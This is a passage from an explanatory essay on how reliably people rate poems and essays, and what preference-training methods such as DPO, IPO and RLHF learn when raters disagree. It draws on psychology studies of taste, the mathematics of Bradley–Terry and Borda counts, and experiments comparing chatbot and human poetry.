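*Shaer* (Abbas, Fakih and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for writing classical Arabic verse, reports the highest agreement on poems. Three raters scored 20 poems from four systems without knowing which system wrote each one. Agreement (alpha) was 0.90 for coherence and about 0.75 for meaning, fluency and poetic quality. These figures are far higher than any from general readers, and they show that close agreement on poems is possible.

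However, the conditions were unusually favourable to agreement. All three raters had helped write the paper, and they used written descriptions of each score from 1 to 5. Raters who share a project and a rubric have already settled many of the questions on which other readers would differ. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) also selected for this shared understanding when it built a test of AI judges. Its 11 expert raters first had to justify critiques of sample texts in terms of its rubric.

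The poems also differed widely, with the systems' average scores for poetic quality running from 2.4 to 4.3. A wide range raises alpha even if raters are no more precise. Suppose two raters' scores for the same poem differ by half a point on average. If scores for two poems taken at random differ by 2 points on average, alpha is 1 − 0.5/2, or 0.75. If the poems are more alike and their scores differ by only 0.75 points, the same half-point disagreement gives an alpha of 0.33. Two poems by one model for one prompt are likely to resemble the second case.

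Gaps between the systems can't fully explain these results. Average scores for coherence ranged only from 3.6 to 4.2, yet coherence had the highest alpha. Perhaps it is easier to judge whether a poem holds together than whether it is good. *TangPoetryBench* (2026) found a similar pattern for pictures that image generators made from Chinese poems. Raters gave scores within one level of each other 95.8% of the time for safety and 90.9% for technical quality, and agreed least on emotional and overall judgements.

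Asking readers a narrower question can make their labels more reliable, but the labels then measure only what was asked. Most readers could agree on which of two poems about the sea rhymes, for example, without agreeing on which is better.

### The consensual assessment technique

Psychologists who study creativity have long needed to score poems, stories and collages without an answer key. They usually use the consensual assessment technique, which Teresa Amabile developed. *Random Forest Predicts Human Ratings of Creative Stories* calls it a gold standard but notes that such scoring is cumbersome.

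The technique replaces explicit criteria with the independent opinions of people who know the field. *A Decision Tree Based Methodology for Evaluating Creativity in Engineering Design* lists Amabile's rules: the judges see the works in random order, don't confer, and rate the works against one another rather than against an outside standard. According to *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues, 2025), the judges also don't know who made each work. Panels average about ten members, and their reliability is often between 0.7 and 0.9.

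Those numbers don't contradict the low kappas above, because they describe the panel's average score rather than the agreement between two of its members. Averaging cancels out individual differences. If *r* is the correlation between two judges' scores, the reliability of the average of *k* judges is

> k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The Spearman–Brown formula relates the reliability of a panel's average rating to the correlation between individual judges. For a panel of ten, a reliability of 0.7 requires a correlation between judges of only 0.19, and a reliability of 0.9 requires 0.47. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* split its raters of photographs into two random halves, whose average ratings had a correlation of 0.976. The average correlation between two individual raters was 0.40. A preference label from one rater is therefore much less reliable than a panel's average.

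The technique can also fail on poems. Ishiguro, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Relationships among creativity indices*, had 88 Japanese students each write three haiku in half an hour about crocuses and the spring breeze. Five judges who taught haiku and language rated the poems. The reliability of their average rating was below 0.20, which by the formula above implies a correlation below 0.05 between two judges. The researchers dropped the haiku from their analysis.

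The same students also made pictures from cut paper, which five art teachers rated with a reliability of 0.75. Haste alone can't explain why the judges disagreed about the haiku, since the students made the pictures in a hurry too. Seventeen syllables may be too little to judge, or haiku teachers may disagree more than art teachers do. One experiment with two panels isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

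The haiku judges did look reliable by another statistic, Cronbach's alpha, which was above 0.80 across the qualities they rated. But as *CWF* points out, Cronbach's alpha measures internal consistency, not agreement between raters. A judge who gave a haiku high marks for one quality tended to give it high marks for related ones, while different judges favoured different haiku. A high "alpha" in a study of poems may be Cronbach's rather than Krippendorff's, which does measure agreement.

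### Shared and private taste

Raters can disagree because they are careless or because they like different things. Collecting more votes averages out the carelessness but doesn't make people with different tastes agree. Psychologists tell the two apart by asking people to rate the same things twice.

*Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains that the correlation between a rater's first and second scores limits how well anyone else's scores could match them. When people rated how dominant a face looked, each person's two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.62, while two different people's scores had a correlation of 0.37. Dividing 0.37 by 0.62 suggests that about 60% of the stable part of these judgements was common to all raters. The other 40% was personal, which psychologists call private taste. For ratings of a face's gender, the two correlations were 0.87 and 0.79,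 so the shared part was about 90%.

*Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* separates shared taste from private taste with a statistical model that estimates the effects of the rater, the object, the session and their combinations. A picture that everybody rates highly counts towards shared taste, while one that a single person rates highly both times, and others don't, counts towards that person's private taste.

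Agreement tends to be lower for things people have made. *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment* compares each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's, and cites agreement of 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for natural landscapes, about 0.39 for architecture and 0.31 for artworks. In *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, private taste accounted for 59% to 75% of the stable differences in how much people liked voices, depending on the kind of singing or speech.

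*Individual Ratings of Vividness Predict Aesthetic Appeal in Poetry* (Belfi, Vessel and Starr, 2017) is the most direct study of this question for poems. Its participants, more than 400 according to the Max Planck Society's *Pictures in your head*, rated haiku and sonnets for how vivid the imagery was, how positive or negative the emotion was, how stirring the emotion was, and how appealing they found the poem. Readers generally agreed on whether a poem's emotion was positive or negative, but disagreed strongly about which poems were appealing.

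Vivid imagery was the best predictor of a poem's appeal, but Pacific Standard's *What Makes a Poem Really Pop?* reports that readers also disagreed about which poems were vivid. Two people who both want vivid images can therefore choose different poems. One may find the chained deckchairs in the free-verse sea poem vivid, while the other finds them merely odd.

Chung and colleagues offer some evidence that such differences are consistent enough to learn. They trained a separate small model on each reader's choices, and it predicted that reader's other choices with 75.8% accuracy. A model trained on majority votes predicted the majority with 67.7% accuracy. The gap suggests that individuals are more predictable than the group, but the comparison favours the personal models. The researchers tested each personal model on ten pairs at a time and kept the best result from ten stages of training.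 With so few pairs, luck alone can produce a good score at one of the stages. They tested the majority model on 200 pairs at a time, so luck had less effect on its score.

### Essays and criticism

A rater can check more in an essay about a poem than in the poem itself, such as whether the quotations and dates are accurate. But an accurate essay can still offer an unconvincing interpretation, and two essayists can disagree about the deckchairs in the sea poem without either making an error.

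Raters may not even agree on where a writer is making a value judgement. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), three linguists in training marked evaluative language in texts from several fields, including art and philosophy. Agreement (alpha) ranged across fields from −0.02 to 0.45 for expressions of appreciation, and from −0.04 to 0.42 for another category, judgement. Choosing the better of two essays could be easier than marking phrases, but the result still makes it risky to assume that prose in the humanities yields reliable labels just because it is less cryptic than verse.

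Readers can agree much more about expository prose with a definite purpose. The readers in *CWF* rated popular science writing on qualities such as trustworthiness and whether it suited their level of knowledge. Alpha was 0.785 among children, who varied more than the other groups. Readers can tell whether an explanation was too difficult, but they have no comparable test for an interpretive essay, especially one meant to be difficult.

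### Where the unreliability comes from

The most basic problem is that there is no ground truth for poems, no independently correct answer against which to check a rater's label. When a rater prefers the less popular poem, the label looks the same whether the rater was careless or unusually perceptive. Researchers who need a standard have to borrow one. Sawicki and colleagues, for instance, used poems sorted by where they had appeared, from a leading magazine to a beginners' forum, which treats the editors' taste as the correct answer.

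Even deciding what counts as a poem can require judgement. In *What is Poetry to an LLM?*, Roslansky describes marking up quoted verse in old books for a Princeton archive. Songs, plays and single lines quoted in prose were hard to classify, particularly without an author or title. Roslansky chose to include doubtful cases.

Reading time is easier to measure. Two of the first 15 people whom Chung and colleagues hired spent less than ten seconds on each pair. A pair contained about 300 words, so reading it all would have meant going at over 1,800 words a minute, several times a normal pace. The researchers removed both people and added attention checks for later participants. Everyone received a flat $100 for the whole task, so faster readers earned more per hour. Poems often need a second reading, and two essays of 2,000 words each would take more than a quarter of an hour to read once. *Tracing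 How Annotators Think* (2025) proposes using eye tracking to record how raters move through the texts, and keeping that record with the label.

A rater may also lack the knowledge a text requires. Readers won't recognise an allusion to a poem they haven't read, for example. In *TangPoetryBench*, where raters connected pictures with classical poems, experts scored 82.7% on a recognition task and crowd workers 75.0%. But hiring experts doesn't guarantee agreement, since the haiku teachers in Japan were experts too.

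People also change their minds. In the study of voices, the average correlation between a person's first and second ratings of the same recordings was only 0.49. Mood, tiredness and the previous recording could all contribute, and there is no obvious reason why ratings of poems would be more stable. Careful studies randomise the order, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did for both the sequence of pairs and which text appeared on the left. This stops position from favouring one side overall, but order can still affect any single label. For example, a rater who has just read six rhymed poems may prefer free verse for that reason alone.

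Careful, well-informed readers may still apply different criteria. In *Results of a Single Blind Literary Taste Test* (2020), people rated how literary they found anonymous fragments of novels. In one fragment, a woman compares herself to Mrs Pacman and then describes eating in clipped, repeated words. One reader gave the fragment 6 out of 7 because this passage was surprising, while another gave it 1 because the style changed so suddenly there. Since both had noticed the same thing, more time or training might not have led them to agree. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found that groups of readers consistently give weight to different features of stories, which makes such disagreements partly predictable.

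To predict individual readers' choices, researchers need to know who gave each label, and a preference pair doesn't include that. If one rater chooses the rhymed poem in all ten pairs and another chooses free verse in the same ten, labels with names attached show two firm and opposite tastes. Without the names, researchers see only an even split, which is what they would expect on average if both raters had chosen at random.

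## What does DPO learn when raters disagree?

Suppose 60% of raters prefer one poem and 40% prefer another. With β set to 0.1, a common choice, DPO's target is a model in which the ratio of the majority poem's probability to the other's is 58 times what it was before training, not a model that writes the two poems in a 60:40 ratio. Because the labels are anonymous, the target is the same whether the 40% were careless or have different taste.

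### From votes to odds

Suppose that many raters compare poem A with poem B, and a share *p* of them chooses A. Each vote for A adds −log σ(margin) to the loss, where the margin is A's implied score minus B's. Each vote for B adds −log σ(−margin). The average is

> loss = −p × log σ(margin) − (1 − p) × log σ(−margin)

A larger margin lowers the first term and raises the second. The two effects balance when σ(margin) = p, meaning that the implied chance of A winning equals the share of raters who chose it. If 60% of raters chose A, the balancing margin is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405.

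The odds of A over B are the probability that the model writes A divided by the probability that it writes B. The margin is β times the change in the logarithm of these odds since the reference model. Dividing by β and undoing the logarithm gives

> odds after training = odds under the reference model × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best model under either DPO or RLHF follows this rule if the votes fit the Bradley–Terry model.

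With β at 0.1, the exponent is 10. An even split leaves the odds unchanged, because 1 to any power is 1. A split of 55 to 45 multiplies the odds by about 7, and 60 to 40 multiplies them by about 58. With β at 1, the 60 to 40 split would multiply the odds by only 1.5. Developers choose a small β so the model can learn clear preferences, but the same setting magnifies weak ones, including any slight preference raters share for familiar phrasing.

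In the earlier example, the reference model was 7.4 times as likely to write the rhymed sea poem as the free-verse one. If 60% of readers choose free verse, the trained model is about 8 times as likely to write the free-verse poem as the rhymed one. If 60% choose rhyme, it is about 426 times as likely to write the rhymed poem as the free-verse one. In both cases, training multiplies the odds of the preferred poem over the other by about 58. If training favoured rhyme by that factor in every pairing of a rhymed poem with a free-verse one, a model that used to rhyme half its poems would rhyme 98% of them.

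### Why real runs stop short

The formula gives the point that training moves towards. To reach it, developers would need many votes on each pair, a model flexible enough to fit them all, and enough training to minimise the loss.

Chen and colleagues measured how far real models are from that point. They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's dialogues. When its loss on unseen pairs was lowest, before it began to overfit, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs in which the reference model gave the rejected text the higher probability. They also tested a published DPO model, Zephyr-7B, which gave the chosen text the higher probability in 54% of pairs after a correction for length. The formula predicted between 86% and 100%, depending on β.

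Longer training isn't a simple fix, because as the 2.8-billion-parameter model moved further from its starting point, it put more pairs in the right order but an AI judge began to rate its answers lower. The factor of 58 shows that nothing in the loss itself limits an answer preferred by a narrow majority to a narrow advantage, but given these results, it isn't a measurement of what happens to poems in practice.

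### One vote per pair

Most preference datasets contain a single vote for each pair, or only the majority's verdict. The preferred response's recorded share of the votes is then 100%, and the loss is −log σ(margin). This is 0.31 at a margin of 1, 0.05 at a margin of 3 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. The loss keeps falling towards zero as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimises it.

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that β can't prevent this, because an infinite margin requires infinite odds whatever the value of β. A few more votes may not help either, since if 80% of all readers prefer a poem, three raters will still all choose it about half the time.

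The problem is worse for the losing texts. When each poem appears in only one pair, a rejected poem has lost its only comparison, and DPO's loss is lowest when the model gives that poem zero probability. Azar and colleagues tested DPO on a toy model that chose among three options. At every strength of regularisation they tried, DPO gave all the probability to an option that always won and none to an option that never won.

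A language model has some protection because it uses the same parameters for every poem. Suppose raters compare 10,000 pairs of poems, each with one rhymed poem and one in free verse, and prefer the rhymed poem in 60% of them. A model that had learned only to detect rhyme couldn't fit every vote, and its best margin would again be 0.405. But a model that can memorise individual poems can fit all 10,000 votes, including the careless ones. According to Azar and colleagues, RLHF has further protection because reward models in practice underfit the votes and give finite scores, so the penalty for drift still has an effect.

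Their remedy for DPO is identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the loss with a squared error:

> loss = (gap − 1/(2τ))²

The gap is the increase in the log-odds of the chosen text over the rejected one relative to the reference model, and τ plays the same role as β. With τ at 0.1, the target gap is 5, which multiplies the odds by 148. If the gap grows beyond 5, the loss rises again. When raters disagree about a pair, each vote for A sets a target of 5 for the gap between A and B, and each vote for B sets a target of −5. The loss is lowest when the gap equals the average target across all votes.

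| Share choosing A | DPO multiplies the odds by (β = 0.1) | IPO multiplies the odds by (τ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 55% | 7 | 1.6 |
| 60% | 58 | 2.7 |
| 73% | about 21,000 | 10 |
| 90% | about 3.5 billion | 55 |
| 100% | no limit | 148 |

The columns don't prove that IPO is always gentler, since setting τ to 0.025 would give a factor of 55 for the 60% majority. Unlike DPO, though, IPO has a limit for a unanimous vote at any setting of τ. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO limits only the ratio between the two texts, not how far each drifts from the reference model. Both poems in a pair can still lose probability to other texts. Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems and left language models to later work.

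### Two camps of readers

This section has so far treated each pair of poems separately. With three poems, it may be impossible to give each poem a single score that reproduces the votes, however many votes there are.

Suppose there is a third sea poem that mixes rhymed and unrhymed lines. 60% of readers rank rhymed first, mixed second and free verse third, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. All readers always choose the poem they rank higher. Rhymed then beats mixed, mixed beats free verse, and rhymed beats free verse, each by 60 to 40.

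Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60% win rate requires a score difference of 0.405. If rhymed leads mixed by 0.405 and mixed leads free verse by 0.405, rhymed must lead free verse by 0.811, which implies a win rate of 69%. But only 60% of readers prefer rhymed to free verse. If developers collect equal numbers of votes on the three pairs, the best compromise is a difference of about 0.27 at each step, which implies win rates of 57%, 57% and 63% instead of 60% for each pair.

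Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, turn this into a general test. For any three texts, the test adds the logarithms of the odds in the votes for the first against the second, the second against the third, and the third against the first. Scores can reproduce the votes exactly only if this total is zero for every three texts. For the two camps it is 0.405 + 0.405 − 0.405, or 0.405. A larger model can't remove this error, because the restriction comes from giving each text a single score.

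*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that training instead finds the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the votes, measured by KL divergence. For the two camps, these probabilities are only three percentage points out. But with β at 0.1, they multiply the reference model's odds of rhymed over mixed by 15 and of rhymed over free verse by 228. If the reference model was equally likely to write any of the three, the trained model would choose the rhymed poem 93% of the time, the mixed one 6% and the free-verse one 0.4%. Free verse, the favourite of 40% of readers, would almost disappear, mainly because β is small rather than because the fit is poor.

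### Three readers and no ranking

Votes can also form a circle. Suppose that three readers rank the same poems as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | Rhymed | Mixed | Free verse |
| Reader 2 | Mixed | Free verse | Rhymed |
| Reader 3 | Free verse | Rhymed | Mixed |

Two of the three readers prefer rhymed to mixed, two prefer mixed to free verse, and two prefer free verse to rhymed. Each reader votes sincerely from a clear ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so the group has no ranking. This is Condorcet's paradox, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in the 1780s.

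If developers collect all three comparisons equally often, the best-fitting scores are equal and DPO leaves the odds between the poems as they were. That is a reasonable response to circular preferences, but *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the fitted scores depend on how the pairs are sampled. Suppose nobody compared free verse with rhymed verse. The other two pairs each have a 2 to 1 majority, so the fitted scores imply that rhymed verse beats free verse 80% of the time, although two out of three readers prefer free verse. With β at 0.1, full training would multiply the odds of rhymed over free verse by about a million.

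*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes methods that drop the single score. One of them, Nash learning from human feedback, treats choosing a model as a two-player game, in which each player picks a model whose texts raters will prefer to the other's. For the circle, the solution is to write each poem a third of the time. But when one text beats every other by a majority, the unrestricted version writes only that text, so for the two camps it would always write the rhymed poem.

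### What the fitted scores measure

When no single score can represent every rater, the fitted score ranks texts by their Borda count, the average chance that a text wins against the alternatives. The name comes from an old voting rule that gives the same ranking. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this result, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends it to DPO, where texts with higher Borda counts gain more probability relative to the reference model.

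A Borda count records how often a text wins but not how strongly raters prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so their votes train the chatbot to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but deprives a minority of information they badly need. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that taking strength of preference into account could also give a few people with extreme preferences too much influence.

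DPO loses the intensity of readers' preferences, so it favours poems that few readers love. Shirali and colleagues give an example with summaries. One third of users strongly want long summaries, one third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer a medium length. Long and short summaries each give more satisfaction on average, but the medium one has the highest Borda count. It wins only 50.3% of its comparisons, so with β at 0.1 DPO would make it just 14% likelier relative to the others. A model trained on average satisfaction would make the long and short summaries each 28 times likelier relative to the medium one. Readers who love rhyme, readers who love free verse and readers who mildly prefer a mixture would produce the same result.

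A text's Borda count also depends on the texts it is compared with. In another of their examples, two groups disagree about which of two texts is better, and a third text makes up 2% of the texts raters see. Raising that share to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the first two, even with unlimited votes. A model's preference between two sea poems could therefore depend on how many limericks were in the training data.

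Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average satisfaction from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. If 60% of readers slightly prefer rhyme, the votes look the same whether the other 40% slightly prefer free verse or can't bear anything else. Raters can also gain by lying. Someone whose favourite is the rhymed poem may vote for free verse over the mixed poem to weaken a close rival.

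*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) compares how far different methods can fall short of the best average satisfaction. Nash learning has the best possible guarantee, while the shortfall under RLHF has no upper limit if developers choose the comparison pairs badly. These are worst cases and don't show how large the shortfall is for any real group of readers.

### When majorities crowd out minorities

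In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show that RLHF makes a model write two texts in the same proportions as the votes if β is 1 and the reference model is equally likely to write either text. With a smaller β, the model writes the majority's choice more often than its share of the votes. If there were no penalty for drifting from the reference model, the best model would write only the majority's choice, even with a majority of 51%.

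Even with β at 1 and a perfect reward model, the trained model keeps the reference model's bias. If 60% of readers prefer the free-verse sea poem to the rhymed one, the trained model is still 4.9 times as likely to write the rhymed one, because the reference model was 7.4 times as likely to. When the reference model almost never writes one of the texts, the trained model won't either, however many readers like it. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case preference collapse.

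They checked two models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, for the conditions that cause it. For each prompt, they generated two answers and compared how likely the reference model was to produce each. One answer was often vastly more likely than the other, whereas the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that length explains much of the imbalance, since every extra token lowers a text's probability. The measurement is therefore weaker evidence about variety than it seems. A particular long poem can be far less likely than a particular short one even if the model writes long poems half the time, because there are many more possible long poems.

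Their fix, preference matching, rewards the model for spreading its probability over many texts instead of penalising it for drift. In theory, if raters split 60 to 40 between two texts, the model then produces them in that ratio. With the simplest version, OPT-1.3B produced near-gibberish, because most possible strings of tokens are meaningless and the method gave them probability too. The researchers then applied the new reward only to texts to which the reference model gave a reasonably high probability. With this change, the distance between the model's preferences and the reward model's was 29% smaller than under standard RLHF for Llama-2-7B, and 41% smaller for OPT-1.3B.

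Preference matching still relies on one score per text. For the two camps, the fitted scores would make the model produce the rhymed poem 43% of the time, the mixed poem 33% and the free-verse poem 25%. The model would still produce free verse, but a third of its output would be the mixed poem, which is nobody's first choice.

### Error or taste?

Every rater in the two camps read carefully. Now suppose that all raters agree that rhymed is best, mixed second and free verse worst, but only one in five reads the poems and the other four click at random. The better poem in each pair gets all the votes of the careful fifth and half the votes of the rest, which is 20% plus 40%, or 60%. All three pairs again split 60 to 40.

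The labels are now identical to those from the two camps, so DPO learns the same model. If the minority votes are random, a developer can ignore them and train the model to write rhymed poems, but if they come from the second camp, ignoring them means that 40% of readers lose the poems they like best. Even the test by Wills and colleagues can't separate the two cases, because the three votes add up to the same total in both.

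More votes solve the first problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if raters' errors are independent and follow the same pattern for every text, the fitted scores rank the texts correctly once there are enough votes. The proof doesn't cover errors that favour one kind of text. If hurried raters regularly miss what is good about difficult poems, collecting more of their votes will only reinforce the mistake.

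When raters' tastes really differ, more votes measure the split more precisely but don't remove it. Developers can make matters worse by collecting many votes and recording only the winner. This removes random errors, but it also makes a public divided 60 to 40 look unanimous, and the loss again has no finite minimum. As with ratings of faces and voices, distinguishing error from taste requires recording who cast each vote and having the same people vote more than once.

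### Repairs for error

Noise-robust losses assume a certain share of the labels is wrong. One simple version treats each recorded vote as 90% likely to be right. The loss for a single vote is then lowest at a margin of log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, instead of at infinity, which prevents the worst overfitting.

Another version estimates what the votes would have been without errors. If a share ε of labels was flipped, an observed share *p* corresponds to a true share of (p − ε)/(1 − 2ε). With ε at 20%, an observed 60% becomes 67%, and the factor on the odds at β = 0.1 rises from 58 to 1,024. This correction is right if the flipped votes were errors, but if they came from readers who like free verse, it treats a third of the minority's votes as mistakes and further strengthens the majority.

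In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) train several models on separate parts of the data and combine them cautiously, favouring texts on which the models agree. This guards against quirks in any one part of the data. It would do little for a minority taste, because each random part would contain roughly the same 60 to 40 split, and the models would agree on the majority's choice.

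### Ties and strength of preference

Many developers avoid training on pairs of answers that are similar in quality. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 3's developers discarded such pairs, and that Qwen2's developers paired the answers a reward model scored highest and lowest. In the paper's experiments on translation and summarisation, adding near-ties to standard DPO made the results worse, though it kept the model closer to the reference model.

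Researchers have adapted DPO so that a pair can also be labelled a tie. In one version, the chance that A wins is σ(margin − α), and the chance of a tie is whatever remains after subtracting both texts' chances of winning from 1. With α at 1.1, two equally good texts tie half the time. A tie label pulls the margin towards zero, and the adapted methods could learn from near-ties without the loss of quality. However, the researchers used automatic scores to find these pairs, and no rater had declared them equal. For poems, a tie would be an accurate label for one reader with no preference, but a poor summary of two readers with strong and opposite preferences.

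Other methods take into account how strongly a rater prefers the winner. The loss becomes −log σ(margin − m), where m is larger for stronger preferences, so the chosen text needs a bigger lead. Because people use rating scales inconsistently, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, propose asking which of two preferences is stronger. With labels derived from language models' scores, this worked better than standard DPO and even better than using the exact score differences. They also found that a model that learned more of the weak preferences predicted labels more accurately but could write worse answers.

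Knowing how strongly raters hold their preferences could restore some of what a Borda count leaves out. But raters can compare the strength of only their own preferences, so they can't say whether their liking for rhyme is stronger than a stranger's liking for free verse. The new loss also keeps falling as the margin grows, so it doesn't solve the problem of single votes.

### Modelling several groups of raters

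Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should give each text a range of scores instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that something missing from the data, such as who the rater was, affects the votes. They tested the idea on Anthropic's dialogues, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The data given to the new model didn't show which criterion each rater had used, so, as expected, the model explained less of the variation in scores when the two sets were combined.

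They then ranked answers by the bottom of each range, which penalises answers that some raters would strongly dislike. The reward model ranked a harmful answer above a safe one in 13% of cases, down from 25%, with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness. This caution makes sense for dangerous requests, but it would favour poems that nobody minds over poems that some readers love and others hate.

Shirali and colleagues examine what DPO could learn if developers recorded more about the raters. If developers know that two labels came from the same person, they can approximately correct DPO towards average satisfaction. An exact correction needs every group of raters to label every pair, and it can use only the pairs on which all groups agree. They prove that no DPO-like loss can also learn from the other pairs and still reach the right answer. The two camps of readers disagree about every pair,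 so the exact method would have nothing to learn from.

They suggest instead training a separate reward model for each group, which costs more but uses all the labels. If developers then average the scores to train one model, its poems are still a compromise. Each of the two groups could get the poems it prefers only if the model had information about which kind of reader was asking.

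## Are the poems most readers prefer the better poems?

A poll of every reader, with careless votes discarded, would show which poem most people prefer, but not whether it is the better poem. In several experiments, people who seldom read poetry preferred a chatbot's poems to those of established poets, while some practised readers who examined the chatbot's poems found them banal. Which raters a developer should trust depends on what makes a poem good, and the main answers to that question call for different raters.

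### Porter and Machery's experiments

The best-known evidence is Porter and Machery's *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024). They chose five fairly short and not very famous poems by each of ten poets. The poets were Geoffrey Chaucer, William Shakespeare and Samuel Butler from before 1700; Lord Byron, Walt Whitman and Emily Dickinson from the nineteenth century; and T.S. Eliot, Allen Ginsberg, Sylvia Plath and Dorothea Lasky from after 1900. They then asked ChatGPT-3.5 for short poems in the style of each poet and kept the first five, regardless of quality.

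In the first experiment, 1,634 people each read ten poems, five by a named poet and five by a chatbot imitating that poet, and guessed which were which. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly less often than chance, and judged the chatbot's poems to be human more often than the real ones. According to Scimex's *Shakespeare or ChatGPT?*, the five poems that people thought least likely to be human were all by real poets.

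In the second experiment, 696 other people rated ten poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty, rhythm and originality. The researchers told one group that poets had written the poems, told another that an AI program had, and told a third nothing about who wrote them. The group told that an AI program wrote them gave lower ratings on 13 of the 14 qualities, whoever had really written the poems. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed the ratings of the 230 people in the third group. On a seven-point scale for how good each poem was, the chatbot's poems averaged 5.30 and the human ones 4.18.

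Porter and Machery think people liked the chatbot's poems partly because they were easier to understand. When readers in the first experiment explained their guesses about who wrote each poem, they complained that it "doesn't make sense" more often about human poems than about the chatbot's. Porter and Machery think the difficulty of such poems is part of their appeal because it rewards study, but few of these readers had the time or interest to study them. Readers also expected to prefer human poetry, so they took liking a poem as a sign that a person had written it.

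The second experiment is weaker evidence than the first. Chen and colleagues point out that its human poems were by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, Eliot and Lasky, while the imitations were of the other five poets. Readers were comparing real Chaucer with imitation Byron, so the gap of 1.12 points partly reflects the choice of poets. Each side also had only five poems, so a single poem scoring two points lower would reduce its side's average by 0.4. Unlike raters for DPO, the readers did not choose between two poems written for the same prompt.

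### Comparisons with newer models

Ordinary readers have responded to models newer than ChatGPT-3.5 in much the same way. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), Marklová, Vinš and colleagues gave GPT-4.5 the openings of 16 Czech poems and asked it to add a stanza to each. Their 126 participants, most of whom were young and seldom read poetry, saw either the model's stanza or the poet's own. They identified the author correctly 45.8% of the time and liked the model's stanzas more (2.0 against 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4).

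This design is closer to a preference pair, since both stanzas continue the same poem. However, readers saw each stanza without the opening, which may have hurt the poets' stanzas more if those stanzas relied on earlier images. For contemporary poems, readers gave the model's stanzas 2.49 for making sense and the poets' 1.61. The model tended to add rhyme where the poet had used none. For example, it continued a free-verse poem set in a jellyfish museum with a rhymed stanza that Marklová and colleagues compare to clichéd romantic verse.

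Readers with more training have given mixed results. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 humanities students and graduates judged 54% of the human poems and 52% of the model's to be human work, which is no real difference. The five Korean literature majors in *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* could more easily tell GPT-5.2's poems from human ones. They gave the human poems an average of 49 out of 80 for naturalness, and the poems GPT-5.2 wrote from a plain prompt 26. The model's score rose to 45 when the researchers guided its use of form. In neither study did readers judge which poems were better.

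### The New York Times quiz

The largest comparison is a quiz that Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson published in The New York Times on 9 March 2026, as Tures, in *Can Human Writers Compete with Humans Using A.I. To Churn Out Material?*, recounts. Claude Opus 4.5 picked passages by well-known authors and wrote its own version of each, and readers chose the one they preferred. SmarterX's *The New York Times Pitted AI Against Legendary Authors* reports that 54% of more than 86,000 people preferred Claude's writing. *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* gives the split for each pair:

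| Human passage | Chose the human | Chose Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Cormac McCarthy, *Blood Meridian* | 50% | 50% |
| Ursula K. Le Guin, *A Wizard of Earthsea* | 51% | 49% |
| Carl Sagan, *The Demon-Haunted World* | 35% | 65% |
| Hilary Mantel, *Wolf Hall* | 56% | 44% |
| Elizabeth Bishop, "The Fish" | 52% | 48% |

Across the five pairs, readers chose Claude's version an average of 51% of the time. Without the Sagan passage, which is popular science, they chose it 48% of the time. The 51% average is therefore weak evidence about literature, where readers were almost evenly divided and slightly preferred Bishop's poem. With β at 0.1, DPO's target for a 52 to 48 split would multiply the odds of Bishop's lines over Claude's by only 2.2, while its target for the science passages would multiply the odds of Claude's version over Sagan's by about 490.

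The design also favoured Claude in some ways. *AI or Humans?* (2026) objects that Claude chose the human samples and that not all of them are especially good, though it adds that any reader of modern American poetry would probably recognise one of them. *a simple question about ai and art* asks why such tests always seem to use short excerpts. The excerpt from "The Fish" covers only the first few sentences of a 76-line poem. The speaker lets the fish go in the last line, so a choice based on the excerpt can't take the ending into account.

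The quiz counted every vote equally, but its closing messages treated only a preference for the human passages as a sign of good taste. As a comment on *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* shows, people who preferred those passages were told they might be "sharply attuned to the qualities that make for great writing", while those who preferred Claude's were told only that the gap was closing.

### What the critics object to

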